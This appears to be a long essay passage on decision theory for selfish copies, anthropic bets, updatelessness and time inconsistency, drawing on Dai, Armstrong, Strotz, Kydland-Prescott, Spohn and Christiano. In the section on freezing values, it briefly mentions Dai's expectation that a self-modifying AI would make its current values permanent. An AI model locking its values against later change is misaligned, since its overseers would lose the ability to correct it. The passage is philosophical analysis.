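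Refusing to update can also backfire. DiGiovanni imagines ten people who are alike in everything they know and think. A fair coin toss decides whether one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Each person in red may take a bet, which in one version wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the jackets are handed out, a policy of accepting is worth ½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25 to each person. A wearer who updates gives heads a probability of only 1/11 and refuses. A wearer who keeps it at 50 per cent still refuses if she cares about everyone and is sure they will all choose alike. But if she doubts that they will, or cares only about her own money, the bet can look worth as much as ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2. She left the number of wearers out of her beliefs because she assumed she would account for it through the others' choices, but she doesn't account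 for it there either.

This is persuasive as an argument about belief, and Psy-Kosh's problem supports it, since Ana reaches 90 per cent by conditioning on an ordinary fact. The evidential half of her reasoning is harder to defend. On DiGiovanni's view, the ten people should bind themselves to say nay if they can, but a decider who is not bound and expects the others to make the same choice should say yea. Yet all ten want the same thing in both cases, and yea brings the charity $150 less on average. DiGiovanni would answer that this average gives equal weight to a coin result that did not occur, and that a decider has no reason to act for the sake of a world that does not exist.

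## Selfish copies: when learning one's position changes what one wants

Ana and the other deciders want the same thing throughout, and only their beliefs change. Selfish copies come to want different things, even though their psychology stays the same. Their values can be described by a function u(*w*, *i*), where *w* is how the world turns out and *i* is the position of whoever is doing the valuing. Both copies in Dai's example inherit this function, but each enters its own position, so the chooser ranks keeping first and the other copy ranks giving first. The person who steps into the machine cannot yet enter either position and has to average over both.

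A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* compares "I" to a file offset, a number that gives the location of some data on a computer's disk. The same number points to different data on another computer.

*Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong 2011), an earlier version of Armstrong's 2017 paper, starts from an axiom of consistency. If two copies of an agent have the same knowledge and preferences, neither will give up anything of value to change the other's decision. Armstrong argues for this axiom on the grounds that a trader could exploit anyone whose preferences will predictably change.

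Selfish copies have to be an exception, because the person in the copying case would pay to change what the chooser does. This leaves a gap in the theory, since one can no longer work out what the copies should do from what their predecessor wanted. Armstrong notes that the same gap can arise without copying. A Sleeping Beauty who doesn't care about days she won't remember is related to herself on Tuesday in the same way that one copy is related to another.

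### The Room 1 bet

Dai tested the theory with a version of Sleeping Beauty from Nick Bostrom. A machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Dai asked Armstrong how much a selfish Beauty who has learned she is in Room 1 should pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads.

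Let the price be *x* dollars. Suppose Beauty does not yet know her room, and is deciding whether to commit to buying the ticket if it turns out to be Room 1. After heads she is certainly there, and gains 1 − *x*. After tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where she would pay nothing, so her expected loss is only *x*/2. The commitment is worth

½(1 − *x*) − ½ · *x*/2 = ½ − ¾*x*,

which is positive at any price below 2/3. Then she learns that she is in Room 1. Heads would still bring her 1 − *x*, but tails would now cost her the whole of *x*. The ticket is worth

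½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*,

and she wants it only below 1/2.

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Buys at any price below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she learns her room | 1 − *x* | −*x*/2 | 2/3 |
| After she learns it is Room 1 | 1 − *x* | −*x* | 1/2 |

Armstrong's explanation is that the news changes her utility as well as her information. Beforehand, she values the tails world at the average of what the two Beauties get there. Afterwards, she values it at whatever the Beauty in Room 1 gets. Someone who cares about the average welfare of everybody in the world responds differently to the same news. She also learns that this is Room 1 and keeps the coin at even odds, but she still counts the Beauty in Room 2, who pays nothing. Tails therefore still costs her *x*/2, and unlike the selfish Beauty, she still buys at any price below 2/3.

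This makes the selfish Beauty easy to exploit. At a price of 60 cents, the commitment is worth 5 cents to her before she knows her room and −10 cents once she knows it is Room 1. A dealer can charge her 4 cents for a contract to buy the ticket at that price, then another 9 cents to cancel it once she learns she is in Room 1. She ends up 13 cents poorer in Room 1 and 4 cents poorer in Room 2, whichever way the coin fell. Armstrong accepts that she may be exploited this way if she breaks her commitments.

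However, both of her calculations keep the probability of heads at 1/2, which is open to challenge. A halfer who doesn't know her room gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Room 1, and 1/4 to tails and Room 2. If she learns that she is in Room 1 and updates in the usual way, her probability of heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, and the ticket is worth buying below 2/3 both before and after she learns this. A thirder starts with 1/3 for each possibility and pays up to 1/2 at both stages, so neither of them reverses her decision.

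One can therefore treat the same fact as a change in belief. The loss on tails was initially *x*/2 because Beauty might have been in Room 2. When she learns that she isn't, Armstrong's calculation simply drops the factor of a half, whereas a halfer who updates moves it into her probability for heads. Updating removes the reversal here because the ticket affects only its buyer. It cannot remove the reversal in the copying case, because giving sends 2 units to someone the chooser no longer values, whatever the chooser believes.

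### A hundred people and a coin

Armstrong justified leaving the coin at even odds with an axiom he added to cover selfish copies. It says that two situations call for the same decision if they offer the same options, the same probabilities and the same payoff to each person deciding. He then compared a selfish Beauty with an average utilitarian, who wants to maximise average welfare, when each is offered his usual coupon, which pays £1 on tails. A selfish Beauty who buys it for *x* loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails. The average utilitarian faces the same payoffs, because both Beauties buy after tails and each gains 1 − *x*, so the average gain is also 1 − *x*. Armstrong concluded that both should pay up to 50p.

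Dai replied with a counterexample in which someone tosses a coin, tells 99 out of 100 random people how it landed, and tells the last one the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" would intuitively pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose this person decides like an average utilitarian who counts only the people who might be "me", meaning those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs *x* dollars, then after heads there are 99 such people, who gain an average of 1 − *x*, and after tails there is one, who loses *x*. The expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so this person should pay no more than 50 cents, as if they had heard nothing.

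Armstrong at first didn't see the problem, because he was averaging over all one hundred people. On that reckoning the ticket is worth

½ · 1/100 · [99(1 − *x*) − *x*],

which is positive at any price below 99 cents. Dai pointed out that this is not the rule that gave 1/2 in Room 1. Averaging over everybody there gives 2/3. Armstrong's provisional answer was that anyone who counts only those who heard "heads" must also allow for how much more likely people are to hear it after heads.

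This seems right, but accepting it means accepting Dai's point. The same allowance applies in Room 1, where a given Beauty is certain to be after heads but has only a 1/2 chance of being after tails, and it raises her price back to 2/3.

Dai adds that an agent without this allowance would never change its betting odds unless its evidence ruled out a possible world. If the universe is infinite and every possible observation happens somewhere in it, the agent would never learn anything. A defender could answer this objection for strangers off the street, who know their own names, so that only one person in each world might be "me", but not for a hundred identical copies. SSA with a minimal reference class has the same difficulty, because some copy hears "heads" however the coin lands.

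### Physical and psychological selfishness

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, by the pseudonymous writer Beluga, raises a different objection to the figure of 50 cents. Suppose a gnome sits in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. A gnome has no goals until a human appears in its cell, and then it adopts that human's goals. It faces four equally likely cases, since it may be in either cell and the coin may land either way. A human appears in three of them, and two of those three are tails. A gnome that sees a human therefore gives tails a probability of 2/3, and advises a selfish human to pay up to 2/3 of a dollar for a ticket that pays on tails. Because the gnome existed before the toss, it can use an ordinary update without deciding what its own existence is evidence of. Beluga sees no reason for the human to ignore the gnome's advice.

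The same gnome gives bad advice to total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. It values the ticket at

⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ · 2(1 − *x*)

and tells them to pay up to 4/5, although the best policy is to stop at 2/3. Beluga identifies this as the mistake that leads to "yea" in Psy-Kosh's problem. A commenter explains why the selfish case is different by looking at the gnome whose cell stays empty. For a total utilitarian, money that a human wastes in the other cell is a real loss, so a gnome that ignores it is not pursuing quite the same goal. A selfish human who was never created loses nothing. The full calculation for selfish humans is

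¼ · 0 + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

which again gives 2/3.

The answer depends on the zero in that formula, which represents a selfish person's indifference to worlds where they don't exist. Armstrong's 2017 version no longer gives a single answer for selfish agents, because it distinguishes two ways to be selfish. It calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for the label. A physically selfish Beauty identifies herself by bodily continuity, so if the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists, she regards that as a world without her. A psychologically selfish Beauty identifies herself by memory and character, so she values whichever of the two exists after heads. After tails, when both exist, each kind of Beauty cares only about herself. Armstrong gives these payoffs, from Beauty's point of view, for buying the coupon at a price of *x*;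 the last two rows are derived from them.

| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | ½ − *x* | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |
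| Buys at any price below | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ in one entry. The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is half the total utilitarian's, so they always make the same choice, while the psychologically selfish Beauty matches the average utilitarian. In ordinary life, where nobody has copies, the two kinds of selfishness lead to the same choices. They can lead to different choices in cases such as a teleporter that scans a traveller, builds a duplicate at the destination and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish traveller would step in without worrying, but a physically selfish one might refuse.

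Armstrong thinks it pointless to ask which kind is really selfish. He would start with preferences and let them fix a useful notion of identity, rather than derive the preferences from a theory of personal identity. Still, one definition may extend the ordinary idea of selfishness better than the other, even if they agree on every familiar case, though the coupon example doesn't help us tell which.

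A selfish person also need not assign zero value to worlds without them. Nolan (2005) argues in *Selfless Desires* that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we do not exist, and that such desires help explain what people do. Someone might, for instance, prefer a peaceful world to a violent one even if they would exist in neither. Nolan presents this as a problem for David Lewis's proposal for a single way of representing the contents of beliefs and desires, including those about oneself. The value Beauty assigns to worlds without her makes no difference to whether she should buy the coupon, because buying it doesn't affect whether she exists. If it did, that value would matter a great deal.

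### Regret under either name

A critic of Armstrong found a further problem with the averaging kind of selfishness, in which a Beauty values her own welfare averaged over everyone she might be. Before she learns her name, she will pay up to 50p for the coupon. If she then learns that she is Sleeping Beauty, she can rule out the world where only Snow White exists. That leaves a probability of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so tails is twice as likely and she will pay up to 67p. By the same reasoning, she will also pay up to 67p if she learns that she is Snow White.

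Suppose the coupon costs 55p. Before she knows her name, buying is worth ½ × 45 − ½ × 55 = −5p. After she hears either name, it is worth ⅔ × 45 − ⅓ × 55, or about 12p. So she would commit in advance to refusing a coupon that she knows she will want whichever name she hears. Commitments that people regret usually bring some benefit in return. In the copying case, the chooser who gives loses 1 unit but the other copy gains 2. Here no one gains from the refusal. The two copies are bound to decide alike, but that doesn't help, because each would rather they both bought.

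Armstrong answered that this agent uses two incompatible sets of values. Before she learns her name, she values whichever person exists after heads, as a psychologically selfish agent does. Afterwards she ignores the world where only the other person exists, as a physically selfish agent does. A Beauty who stayed psychologically selfish would keep counting that world and stay at 50p under either name. He also noted that a similar paradox arises for the other kind of selfishness if one copy buys a ticket that pays out only to the other.

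His answer removes the inconsistency, but it requires someone who knows that she is Sleeping Beauty to bet as though a world containing only Snow White might still be the real one. A halfer has a less demanding reason to stay at 50p. She had an even chance of being Sleeping Beauty whether the coin landed heads or tails, so learning her name gives her no evidence about the coin. The regretful Beauty makes the same mistake as the selfish Beauty in Room 1. She builds the chance of being one copy or the other into her values, and that chance disappears when she learns which one she is.

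### Dai's three designs

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how one would build a selfish agent. There seem to be three options. The agent's utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that maximises a reward it receives through its own inputs. The agent could instead have fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of itself. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

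The copying case distinguishes them. The agent that values its own perceptions hopes beforehand that the chooser will give, since it may have the experiences of either copy. The agent whose concern narrows also hopes for this, because both copies will share all the observations it has made so far. But when one copy observes that it is the chooser, it stops caring about the other copy, which hasn't made that observation.

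| What the agent values | What the chooser does | Does the agent want to change itself beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | Keeps 1 unit | Yes |
| Whoever fits a fixed description | Serves whoever the description fits | No |
| Everyone at first, then only those who share its observations | Keeps 1 unit | Yes |

Dai calls the two agents that would change themselves not reflectively consistent, and notes that both also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The agent with a fixed description has no reason to change, but humans are not born that way. Dai thinks humans may have one of the other two designs, or may have started with one and since turned themselves into agents with fixed descriptions.

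One commenter finds nothing mysterious in this, because people are connected only to their own nervous systems, feel only their own pleasures and pains, and so tend to care only about those. Dai replies that this is the perception-based design, which has the instability just described. Other commenters doubt that AIXI could represent a copy of itself, since it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate and no computer can run AIXI exactly. But the argument about copying applies to any agent that values its own experiences and expects to have a successor in each position, so it doesn't depend on AIXI.

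Another commenter suggests that natural selection could have produced "me first" preferences from random ones. Agents that put all their effort into their own survival would last. Small groups whose members protected one another might do well for a while, but would decay as members died or helped the wrong individuals. This may explain how people became selfish, but it doesn't settle whether they should want to stay that way.

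### Freezing or rewinding

Suppose that an agent whose concern narrows with each observation becomes able to rewrite its own values. Judged by its current values, its best move is to make those values permanent so that later observations cannot narrow them further. Dai expects an AI of this design to do that.

A human who decides that observations should never have changed their values might instead regard the changes so far as mistakes and return to their earlier values. The two options give very different results for a copy that already knows it is the chooser.

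- If it freezes its present values, it keeps its 1 unit and will never care about the other copy.
- If it rewinds to just before the copying, it values both copies equally and gives the other copy 2 units.
- If it rewinds to before its first observation, it cares about everyone, and would give up its unit to bring a stranger anything more than 1.

Dai notes that someone who rewinds all the way is no longer selfish. This is because the design begins with concern for everybody. A person who has only ever valued their own experiences has no wider concern to go back to, unless they imagine not yet knowing who they are and ask what they would have wanted then.

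By its present values, the chooser loses 1 unit by rewinding and gains nothing, so its own decision theory would never recommend rewinding. Dai argues that humans judge their decision theory both by its own standards and by something Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which nobody has managed to specify. Dai leaves the question open and mentions a third possibility, that one might keep an unstable way of deciding because one values not having too alien a mind.

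In a later exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai gives an argument for rewinding. Suppose someone resolves that, if they ever stop letting new information change their plans, they will go back to the beliefs they hold today. When the time comes, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had happened to know of the idea. It is then hard to say why they should go back to today's beliefs and no further. DiGiovanni replies that failing to rewind would be a mistake only from the standpoint of an earlier self choosing between plans, not from that of the person who now has to act.

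DiGiovanni's reply seems stronger for an agent whose only standard is what it values now. It is weaker for people who already regard some of their past changes of heart as lapses, but they would need a way to tell a lapse from growing up, since few adults would want their ten-year-old self to control their values.

### Whether selfishness is stable

Armstrong goes further and suggests that selfishness is an unstable concept, because agents that can change their definition of selfishness will be motivated to do so. Suppose an agent values all its future selves, cares about nobody else, and considers only what its actions cause. If someone is about to duplicate it, it wants the duplicates to value each other, since it expects to benefit from what either of them receives. But if each duplicate inherits the original concern for "my own future selves", the two become rivals. To protect what it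 values now, the agent has to give its successors different values from its own, much as a person who discounts the future unevenly may want to restrict their own later choices.

In the copying case this change is worth half a unit, so an agent that thinks it has a chance *q* of ever facing such a choice should give up no more than *q*/2 units for it. Someone who never expects to have a copy has no reason of this kind to change.

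The conclusion that copies should value each other also depends on the original valuing both. Suppose a physically selfish person knows that their own body will wake in the left-hand bed and a new duplicate in the right-hand bed, and that a coin will decide which of the two gets to choose. The original cares only about the person who will wake in the left-hand bed.

| What each copy does if it is the chooser | Expected value to the left-hand person |
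|---|---|
| Both keep | ½ × 1 = 0.5 |
| Both give | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Left-hand copy keeps, right-hand copy gives | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 |

This person would like to change what the copies want, but would most like the right-hand copy to serve the left-hand one and get nothing back. They would therefore build a fixed description of the left-hand person into the copies' goals, making those goals perfectly stable but not at all altruistic.

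Armstrong admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone who regards their self at each moment as a new person and cares nothing for any of the later ones. Such a person would have no reason to adjust their successors' values. They would probably die soon, but wouldn't count that as a loss. Armstrong can reasonably set such people aside, since he thinks that something with no concern for even its closest future self can hardly reach decisions or count as an agent.

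A more serious weakness is that the agent wants its copies to act differently, and changing their values is only one way to achieve that. A device that automatically hands over the 2 units would work just as well and leave both copies equally selfish. Armstrong himself lists commitments and updateless choice as alternatives to valuing all copies equally. So the instability comes from combining indexical preferences with the freedom to act on them later. Agents with a shared goal can also want to restrain their future selves, as Yudkowsky's paperclip makers do before they see their rooms. But they may be able to solve the problem by changing how they form beliefs or count the effects of a choice. Those changes would not make the chooser in Dai's example give.

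An agent has this motive only before the copying. If the original did nothing before stepping into the machine, a selfish chooser who knows its position gains nothing by coming to value the other copy. The argument also gives the original no reason to extend its concern to strangers, because it expects to benefit from whatever either copy receives but not from what strangers receive.

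## How the problem relates to time inconsistency

The person about to enter the copying machine expects to want something different later, and would pay to stop themselves from acting on it. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone predictably ends up preferring a different act from the one they planned. Its two well-known sources are impatience and the need to shape what other people expect. Selfish copies are more like impatient people, although selfishness between copies lacks the consistent form that impatience has.

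### Impatience and the moving "now"

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that someone who has chosen the best way to spend a fixed stock of wealth over time will generally not keep to the plan if they are free to reconsider it, even if nothing unexpected happens.

The trouble comes from one way of weighting future pleasures. A person may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday. That reason depends on the calendar and is the same however near the day is. They may also care less about the champagne because it is far off, and that reason weakens every day. Let λ(*d*) be the weight they put on a pleasure *d* periods away, and u(*t*) the pleasure they get at date *t*. At date *τ*, a plan is worth

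Σ λ(*t* − *τ*) · u(*t*).

As *τ* moves forward, every delay shrinks. The plan is certain to remain the best one only if the relative weights of the remaining dates stay the same. The ratio λ(*d* + 1)/λ(*d*) must therefore be the same number *k* at every delay, which makes λ(*d*) = *k*^*d*. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the harmony case. Someone who discounts this way gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, so they plan to divide their spending between those years in the same way at both times.

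Psychologists have found that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller, earlier one when it comes close. A hyperbolic discounting formula produces this pattern. Suppose a reward's value is its amount divided by one plus the number of weeks until it arrives, and someone can have either $100 or $150 a week later.

| Weeks until the $100 is available | Value of the $100 | Value of the $150 |
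|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 |

Ten weeks ahead, this person plans to wait for the $150, but on the day they take the $100. An exponential discounter compares 100 with 150*k* at any distance, so they always wait if *k* is 0.9 and always take the $100 if *k* is 0.5. The discounter with a *k* of 0.5 is extremely impatient but never reverses a plan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of hyperbolic discounting over a lifetime, someone sincerely plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save arrives, prefers one more small indulgence first.

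People who foresee this can bind themselves, or plan only what they will carry out, which later writers call sophisticated choice. They might also be resolute and do what they planned. Strotz chose to have his salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. That interest is the same kind of fee as the half unit that Dai's egoist would pay before the copying.

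### Policies that other people anticipate

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that policymakers can have reason to abandon a plan even if their goals never change. In their argument, everyone agrees on the goals, and the policymakers know what their own actions will do. Suppose it is best for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. If the government announces that it won't build dams or levees, people who understand its goals won't believe it. They will build the houses, and the government will then protect them. Similarly, the promise of a patent encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it.

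Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation matches expectations, and each point of inflation above expectations lowers it by half a point. Let the social cost be the unemployment rate plus one sixteenth of the square of the inflation rate.

| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 4% inflation |
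|---|---|---|
| Public expects 0% | Cost 5 | Cost 4 |
| Public expects 4% | Cost 7 | Cost 6 |

If the public would believe whatever the government announced, the best policy to announce would be zero inflation, with a loss of 5. But once the public has signed wage contracts on that basis, the government can reduce the loss to 4 by creating inflation. Its best choice is 4 per cent inflation, whatever people expect. The public can work this out, so it expects 4 per cent, and the loss is 6 with no reduction in unemployment.

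Kydland and Prescott stress that time inconsistency does not come from short-sightedness. Each policymaker takes full account of the future but ignores the effect of the present decision on choices that people made earlier, when they were trying to predict it. An exponential discounter in charge of the central bank would face the same temptation.

The time inconsistency problem closely resembles Newcomb's problem, with the public as the predictor. The economist Basil Halperin, in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, credits Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter with noticing in 1982 that the four outcomes have the same ranking in both problems. Halperin concludes that Newcomb's problem needs no new decision theory. He argues that it is right to commit to one box beforehand and to take both on the day, and that the only mistake is to ask what to do without specifying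 when the decision is made.

Halperin tentatively applies time inconsistency to a prisoner's dilemma between clones. Before the cloning, the original would commit to cooperating, but afterwards each clone would want to defect. The description fits, but the mechanism is different from the central bank's, because a selfish clone no longer wants what its original wanted, while the bank wants the same thing at both dates.

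### What changes between the plan and the act

In all these cases, someone can foresee that they will later rank the options differently than they do now. The cases differ in why the ranking changes and in what stake the later self has in the plan.

| Case | What changes | Does the one who must keep the plan benefit from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | "Now" moves, and with it the weight on each date | Not by their ranking that day, but they have $150 a week later |
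| Announced policy | The public has already acted on its expectations | Yes, if the public believed the plan: cost 5 rather than 6 |
| Selfish copies | "I" narrows from two people to one | No |
| Psy-Kosh's deciders | The probability of tails | Yes, on the prior average, though not on Ana's updated estimate |

The third column affects which arguments one can give someone tempted to defect. One can tell the impatient person that they will soon be glad they waited, and the government that it enjoys low inflation expectations only because people thought it would keep its word. Neither argument applies to the chooser in Dai's example, who has received nothing from the plan and never will.

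This also limits an analogy from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. She compares selfish copies to hyperbolic discounting because both involve copies of the same person whose values disagree, across places in the first case and across times in the second. She thinks rational agents should settle such disagreements by negotiating internally. A person's successive selves have plenty to negotiate about, because today's self has usually gained from some earlier self's restraint. Two copies could also strike a bargain before they know which of them will choose, but once the chooser knows its position, the other copy has nothing to offer it.

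### Is there a consistent way to favour oneself?

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He imagined a family of brothers, each of whom cares to some extent about all of them. The oldest controls the yearly income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next brother, who has his own favourites, takes over. The oldest can tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he prefers while he still can.

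If "now" and "I" work so similarly, an argument for a particular way of discounting the future might also bear on how copies should value each other. In *Indexical utility*, Spohn (2024) argues for exponential discounting without relying on the harm done by reversals. He starts from the difference between valuing "$100 in a week" and valuing "$100 on 8 November". On 1 November, both might be worth 10 to someone. A day later, $100 on 8 November is worth 11, while $100 in a week is still worth 10. The indexical preference, stated relative to "now", hasn't changed, but the value of receiving $100 on a given date has.

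Someone who has lost track of the date can't be sure how the two match up. Spohn proposes that they take an average. If a payment on date *t* is *d* days away with probability *x* and *d* + 1 days away with probability 1 − *x*, its value is

v(*t*) = *x* · u(*d*) + (1 − *x*) · u(*d* + 1),

where u gives the indexical values. Postponing the payment by a day gives

v(*t* + 1) = *x* · u(*d* + 1) + (1 − *x*) · u(*d* + 2).

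These equations are compatible with any pattern of discounting. Spohn then assumes that the rate at which the value falls, v(*t* + 1)/v(*t*), equals one of the two rates the person would use if they knew the date, u(*d* + 1)/u(*d*) or u(*d* + 2)/u(*d* + 1). He sees no reason why uncertainty about the date should affect the rate. But under the equations, v(*t* + 1)/v(*t*) is a weighted average of those two rates. Since both have some weight, the average can equal one of them only if they are the same, so the rate must be constant and the discounting exponential.

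The argument depends mostly on the extra assumption. A hyperbolic discounter might value a payment at 1 today, 1/2 tomorrow and 1/3 the day after. If they think it equally likely that the payment is due today or tomorrow, they value it at 0.75, and a day's postponement reduces this to about 0.42, which is 56 per cent of the original value. If they knew the date, the figure would be either 50 or 67 per cent. An answer in between is not obviously incoherent. Spohn allows that one could stop at the averages, and is unsure how much his argument adds to the older ones. He also notes that it concerns only people whose indexical preferences stay fixed. In Halevy's 2015 experiments, 45 to 60 per cent of the subjects had fixed indexical preferences, and around 80 per cent of those were also consistent over time.

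Spohn discusses only "now" and sets other indexicals aside, but his averaging step also applies to copies. Suppose each copy gives its own welfare a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of *w*. A copy that doesn't know which bed it is in should value a unit for the left-hand copy and a unit for the right-hand copy equally, at ½ · 1 + ½ · *w*. When it learns that it is on the left, these values become 1 and *w* respectively, while the value of "a unit for me" remains 1 throughout. This calculation describes the reversal precisely but doesn't remove it.

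The extra assumption has a much stronger effect on copies than on dates. An agent can satisfy it over time with any constant degree of impatience, but a copy can satisfy it only by not favouring itself at all. This is because the assumption would require the relative weight of the two copies under uncertainty, which is 1, to equal the relative weight for a copy that knows its position, which is *w* or 1/*w*. These are equal only if *w* = 1.

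A direct test of consistency gives the same result. Suppose the chooser can either keep *a* or give the other copy *b*. The original wants the chooser to give whenever *b* > *a*, but the chooser will give only if *wb* > *a*. With *w* = 0.6, the chooser would give up 1 unit so that the other copy gets 2, but not so that it gets 1.5, although the original wants the chooser to give in both cases. The original and the chooser agree for all stakes only if *w* = 1.

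The difference arises because time runs in one direction, so an exponential discounter only has later days left to decide about, and the relative weights of those days stay the same. Copies, however, exist at the same time, and each can benefit the other. One copy weights the two of them 1 to *w*, and the other weights them *w* to 1. They could still agree if both favoured the same copy, but their preferences would then use a fixed description, as in Dai's second design, and would no longer be selfish in the indexical sense.

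People's preferences about pain can change with their position in time. In a variation on a case from Derek Parfit, a patient wakes in hospital with amnesia. They either had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful nine-hour one tomorrow. Most people would hope for the first, although a week earlier they would presumably have chosen the shorter operation. This change usually does little harm because nobody can move pain into the past, but a copy can shift pain onto another copy.

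### A person who becomes "more parochial"

Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that much of what people call updatelessness is about keeping one's preferences stable. An updateless agent judges policies by the probabilities it started with, not by what it has since learned, and follows the best one. Christiano thinks updatelessness often describes what a person cares about, though its defenders usually present it as a rule for making decisions.

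He begins with an imaginary creature whose goals change every midnight. It wants to create beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday. The creature is rational each day. On Monday it would like to prevent the change, but on Tuesday it has no special reason to resume Monday's projects, even though the same body pursued them.

Christiano then argues that he is such a creature. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8. If someone has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears silence. A minute after the bell rings, he would much prefer it to be the Paul who hears silence. This change could be explained by his having learned which world is real, so he gives a second example in which both Pauls are real. Someone duplicates him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, and a bell rings in only one of them. Each copy is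 indifferent about whose toe gets stubbed until he hears the bell or the silence, and then he cares about his own.

A critic could still say that Paul cared about himself all along and didn't know which copy he was. Christiano replies that before the duplication, Paul knows everything relevant and cares about both copies. By the time the bell has rung, he has become "more parochial" and cares about only one. One can describe this as a change of preferences, or as a fixed preference for "the real me" where the meaning of "me" has changed. Christiano considers the choice between these descriptions a matter of wording.

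If both copies would instead give their money to a good cause, either would pay $1 so that the other gets $2, before or after the bell. But if there is only one Paul, and the bell either rings or doesn't, even an altruist must also decide whether he still cares about the people in the world that turned out not to exist. Christiano thinks rational minds could differ on this.

### Two transparent boxes

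He applies the idea to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes are transparent. The small box always contains $1,000. The big box contains $10,000 if an accurate predictor expects the person to leave the small box whatever they see in the big one. Otherwise it is empty. If a person looks and finds the big box empty, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that the person should take the $1,000. But before looking, the same person would have committed to leaving it. An evidential decision theorist would even have preferred not to look.

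The exact rule for filling the big box matters. A commenter on the post *Coherent Care* recommends leaving the small box if the big one is full and taking it if the big one is empty. This policy works well if the predictor considers only what the person would do on seeing a full box.

| What the person would do | Payoff under Christiano's rule | Payoff if only the response to a full box counts |
|---|---|---|
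| Always leave the small box | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Leave it only if the big box is full | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Always take it | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under Christiano's rule, the best policy requires the person to walk away with nothing if they see an empty box. In his view, they refuse because looking changes their preferences. Before looking, they care about every version of themselves in proportion to its probability, but once they see the empty box, they stop caring about any version that sees a full one.

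The conflict is clearest if the predictor works by running detailed simulations. There are then three copies of the person, one real and two simulated. One simulated copy faces a full box and the other faces an empty one. A selfish copy who sees an empty box takes the small box, since it may be the real person and get $1,000, while leaving the money could only help somebody else. An altruistic copy may well leave the money, because that could bring $10,000 to the real person, who would spend it equally well.

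This makes the selfish case look much like Dai's, but a commenter pointed out one difference to Christiano. If no simulations are involved, leaving the small box doesn't make anyone who sees a full box richer. It only makes such a person more likely to exist. In the copying case, the other copy exists whatever the chooser does, and gains 2 units.

### Stable goals and the interests of later selves

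If Christiano is right, the chooser who keeps 1 unit reasons correctly but wants something that its original did not. That seems correct for selfish copies but less convincing as an account of updatelessness in general, because agents with stable goals face reversals too. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that exponential discounting removes one kind of inconsistency, yet causal and evidential decision theorists still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. They would refuse even if all the money went to charity.

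Christiano can answer that they, like Psy-Kosh's deciders, have stopped caring about the world in which the coin fell the other way. But Ana would say that she learned something about the coin, and calling this a change in what she cares about blurs the distinction between wanting and believing. The answer also doesn't work for Three Awakenings, where there is no coin and no unreal world to stop caring about, but a causal decision theorist can still end up with $100 instead of $200. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz finds that some forms of causal decision theory let agents choose a plan that they cannot rationally carry out, even when their basic desires are stable and they learn nothing relevant between their choices.

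One moral objection to the remedy is that if Monday's creature and Tuesday's creature are different agents, a creature that fixes its values on Monday imposes them on somebody else. One commenter compared this to brainwashing a person into agreeing with you, and argued that altruism means helping others with what they care about. Strotz had raised a similar worry about binding oneself. He asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and which of a person's selves should have the final say over a trust that the person later wants to revoke.

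Christiano largely agrees that a changing creature should respect its successors' values as it would respect other people's. He makes an exception for changes like the one in transparent Newcomb, because the values a person has before looking are already a reasonable compromise between all the people they might become. If someone's preferences are about to change at random into either A or B, he thinks it is worth giving something up to have them become a suitable mixture of the two instead.

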